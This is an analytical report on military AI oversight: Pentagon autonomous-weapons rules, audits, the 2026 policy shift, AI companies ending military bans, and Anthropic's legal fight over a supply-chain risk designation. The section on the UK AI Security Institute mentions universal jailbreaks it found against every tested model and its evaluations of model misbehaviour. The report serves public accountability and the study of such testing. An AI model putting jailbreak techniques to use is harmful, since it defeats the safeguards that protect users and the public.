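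Each review has seven conditions. Before development, officials check that the program has a plan for realistic tests, including tests against enemy interference. Before use, they check the test results and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Later software changes require new tests.

This approval process is stricter in one respect than the safety frameworks of AI companies. All three officials have to agree, and they rank above the weapon program, whereas OpenAI's leaders can override their internal safety advisers.

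The directive also has a limited scope. It doesn't require senior reviews for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or for supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that isn't a weapon, so a language model that drafts a list of targets for a human planner would probably not need a review. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software behind an attack as a weapon system in its own right.

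The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons either. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to launch a weapon that will later choose its own target. Even officers have misunderstood this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who said in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision cycle, and says bluntly that he was wrong.

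The Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Its staff must remain responsible for AI, limit unintended bias, understand how systems work, test them throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

### Speed becomes the priority in 2026

On June 5, 2026, a memorandum from President Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI for national security and the related guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. The memorandum calls for the most advanced models "without delay", but also for rigorous testing, and it orders agencies to write standard test methods within 120 days.

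Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. No updated directive appears to be public as of early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned about the order within a week, asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organization EPIC, calls the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties lip service.

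Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee in June backed rules emphasizing human judgment and also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Both parts of that recommendation could become law, though they are in tension.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027, as the date for initial operations. The deadlines Vincent lists concern guidance, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander. None concerns testing, though a memo that short might not mention it.

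### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has mostly found that the Pentagon lacked basic management tools. The Pentagon had identified at least 685 AI projects by April 2021, but in March 2022 GAO found that it had no high-level plan for completing its inventory of them. In June 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had issued no department-wide guidance on buying AI and made four recommendations. That December it found that the Pentagon had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce. An organization that can't list its AI projects or the people working on them will struggle to show that it has tested everything it should.

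Secrecy did not guarantee good security either. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found that military organizations and contractors did not consistently protect the data behind their AI projects by enforcing strong passwords, watching their networks for unusual activity or scanning for weaknesses. These are failures at the lowest of RAND's five security levels, which covers attacks by amateurs. The audit is six years old and covered a limited set of projects, but the inspector general had inside access, so it is better evidence than most of what the public has about companies' security.

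The third auditor is the Pentagon's operational test office. Under Directive 3000.09, it helps set the standards for testing autonomous weapons and approves test plans for the largest programs. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 45, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The military services still run their own tests, so testing did not necessarily fall by half. But the office exists because a service that wants a weapon may be too easily satisfied with it, and fewer staff are now available to check the services' testing.

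None of these audits examined whether a particular autonomous weapon had gone through the reviews the directive requires. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly refused to discuss any specific weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the rules. The rules are public, but researchers can't tell how many weapons have passed, failed or received a waiver.

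### The British armed forces

Britain also has public rules but little public information about individual systems. According to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, Britain's military AI rule of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine promises "meaningful human control". Forty-two states endorsed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. The American policy requires human judgment but doesn't mention control, so an allied officer could reasonably read the British standard as stricter.

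Parliament provides some outside scrutiny. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". The government declined the committee's request to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes rules about such weapons hard to audit because it is unclear which weapons they cover.

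### Four companies drop their bans

The armed forces could become large buyers of commercial models partly because the companies changed their own rules.

| Company | Stated motive | Earlier position | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety, with high doubt | Usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses | Removed the ban in January 2024 |
| Anthropic | Safety | General usage limits applied to governments too | Allowed exceptions for selected agencies, including foreign intelligence work, in June 2024 |
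| Meta | Commercial | License for its Llama models barred military use | Exempted US agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |
| Google | Scientific (as Google DeepMind) | AI principles of 2018 ruled out weapons | Removed that pledge in February 2025 |

These changes took 13 months and involved companies with three different motives. The two with a safety motive moved first, so that motive didn't make them slower to work with armed forces. The changes seem more likely to have had a common cause. Defense contracts were growing, rivalry with China had become a popular argument in Washington, and a company that refused military work could expect a competitor to take it.

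The Future of Life Institute added military use to the July 2026 edition of its index. It reports that xAI promises to deploy military AI "without ideological constraints", and that Mistral bases its defense work on European sovereignty but disclaims responsibility for how customers use it. The US government alleges that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba support China's armed forces. Z.ai and Alibaba deny this.

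The index's reviewers explicitly criticized only one company, Anthropic, for its military work. They credited the company for its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons but objected to "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. When a reporter asked about the strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He added that such a use wouldn't cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

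That answer weakens the case for red lines as a safety practice. The limits would not have ruled out one of the worst outcomes critics have connected with the model, and the company couldn't tell what its model had done. The reviewers' criticism also falls somewhat unevenly on Anthropic, since other companies seek similar work but Anthropic entered the field early enough to have a record to criticize.

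### Anthropic refuses "any lawful use"

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contracts allowed a wide range of national-security work but prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

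In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion at length, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept the new term by February 27, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

Amodei's public reasons were that current models weren't reliable enough for weapons without human control, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data about people into detailed profiles. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in unlawful mass surveillance and did not want AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (quoted by WFMD).

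If both statements were sincere, the two sides disagreed very little about what the military should do with Claude, so the Pentagon could have accepted the limits, or Anthropic could have trusted the law, with little loss. They disagreed about who sets limits, and especially about who can change them later. The Pentagon's directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the government can rewrite that directive. Trump ordered a rewrite three months later. Anthropic wanted a limit that the government couldn't remove on its own.

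The Pentagon also had a serious argument. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and a software supplier doesn't. In a memorandum setting out the concern, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record connected the incident with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the incident raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

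On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so on March 3. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon used a rare legal power instead of ordinary procurement channels.

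Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks and accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. Altman said the agreement still reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. OpenAI and Anthropic named similar limits, but OpenAI was willing to rely much more on existing law to enforce them.

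Anthropic's refusal is among the better evidence that a company can act on a safety motive despite the financial cost. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, only a little over 1% of what the company earned in the third quarter of 2026, but the designation threatened its business with thousands of defense contractors. However, the refusal concerned limits on use, which are closest to release staging among the four practices, so it provides little evidence of how well Anthropic tests or protects its models.

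### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in late March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the designation under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war.

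| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Older procurement law for defense systems, with a narrower definition of risk | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation set aside | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| View of the government's reasons | Retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
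| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The California ruling also dealt with the government's broadest measure. The district court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) noted that officials had banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government had by then submitted the evidence behind its decisions, and the court called the record "slim." The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that the court found unconstitutional retaliation. After the ruling, Anthropic told Axios that it remained focused on working with the government on national security.

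A month later the D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the 2018 law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it doesn't require a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could change the model's behavior without a kill switch. The Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old version forever.

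Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" more narrowly, as requiring deception, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had openly enforced restrictions written into its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Her reading fits ordinary language better, since few people would describe an openly stated contract term as manipulation. The majority's practical worry still deserves some weight, because a military can't plan around a tool whose behavior a supplier may change. But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by buying from someone else, without declaring the supplier a security risk.

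On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists the case as still open in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

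Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or significantly change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, unless agency heads grant a waiver of up to a year.

Release staging relies on a developer's power to withdraw a faulty model, which protects the public, but the Pentagon sees that power as a threat to operations. A supplier might address both concerns by giving the government a say over withdrawals, but its power to stop a dangerous model would then depend on the customer most reluctant to lose the model.

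### A security body that publishes its tests

The UK AI Security Institute, whose tests of Claude and GPT models appear throughout the release record, shows that an organization with a security mission can make its safety work public. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasize crime and national security. It belongs to the science ministry and doesn't build frontier models or buy them for the military.

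The institute publishes far more about dangerous abilities than the Pentagon does. It has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models and said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. When it reported on GPT-6 Astra this month, it disclosed its own setup error, which an organization concerned mainly with its image could have left out.

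In 2025 the institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", which offers a small natural test of whether a stated reason affects practice. It kept publishing detailed results, including on how models misbehave as well as how people misuse them. Its staff and much of its research program stayed in place, which probably mattered more than the name.

The institute's role makes openness easier. When it reports that a model can break into a network, the finding mostly embarrasses the developer and reveals nothing about British weapons. The institute depends on developers for access, cannot block a release, and has sometimes had too little time to finish its work. The trends report mostly described models as a group, so readers couldn't use it to rank companies. The institute keeps some details private, such as how to get around a model's safeguards against biological weapons.

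### What classification hides

The public record supports two parts of the expected pattern. The Pentagon has formal testing rules, and it discloses little about how it applies them. The record doesn't support the expectation of strong security. Withholding information from the public doesn't protect it from theft, and the 2020 audit found poor protection despite the secrecy.

| Question | What the public can see | What it can't check |
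|---|---|---|
| Does the Pentagon test autonomous weapons thoroughly? | Directive 3000.09 and GAO's audits of management | Results for individual weapons; approvals, refusals and waivers |
| How does it stage their use? | The two required reviews | Which weapons are at which stage |
| How well does it protect models? | The 2020 audit | Current defenses and most breaches |
| How does it use commercial models? | Contract disputes and press reports | Instructions, records and results on classified networks |
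| What are the current rules? | The June memorandum | Its classified annex, which was due in September |

Some military programs may therefore test more thoroughly than any company, and others may hardly test at all. A program that publishes nothing about its testing could be either kind. The same problem arose with Palantir and Scale AI in the audit of companies' White House promises.

Classification also limits what a supplier can know, as Amodei's answer about the Minab strike showed. Anthropic can monitor ordinary customers for misuse and publish what it finds, but it can't do this on a classified network it isn't allowed to see. Whatever the developer's motive, outsiders then depend on the military's records to learn how the model is used.

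Not all of this secrecy is needed to protect weapons. The Pentagon could publish how many systems it reviewed under Directive 3000.09 each year, how many it rejected and how many received waivers, without naming any of them. Congress and the public would then know whether the reviews ever stop a system, and the figures would reveal very little to an enemy.
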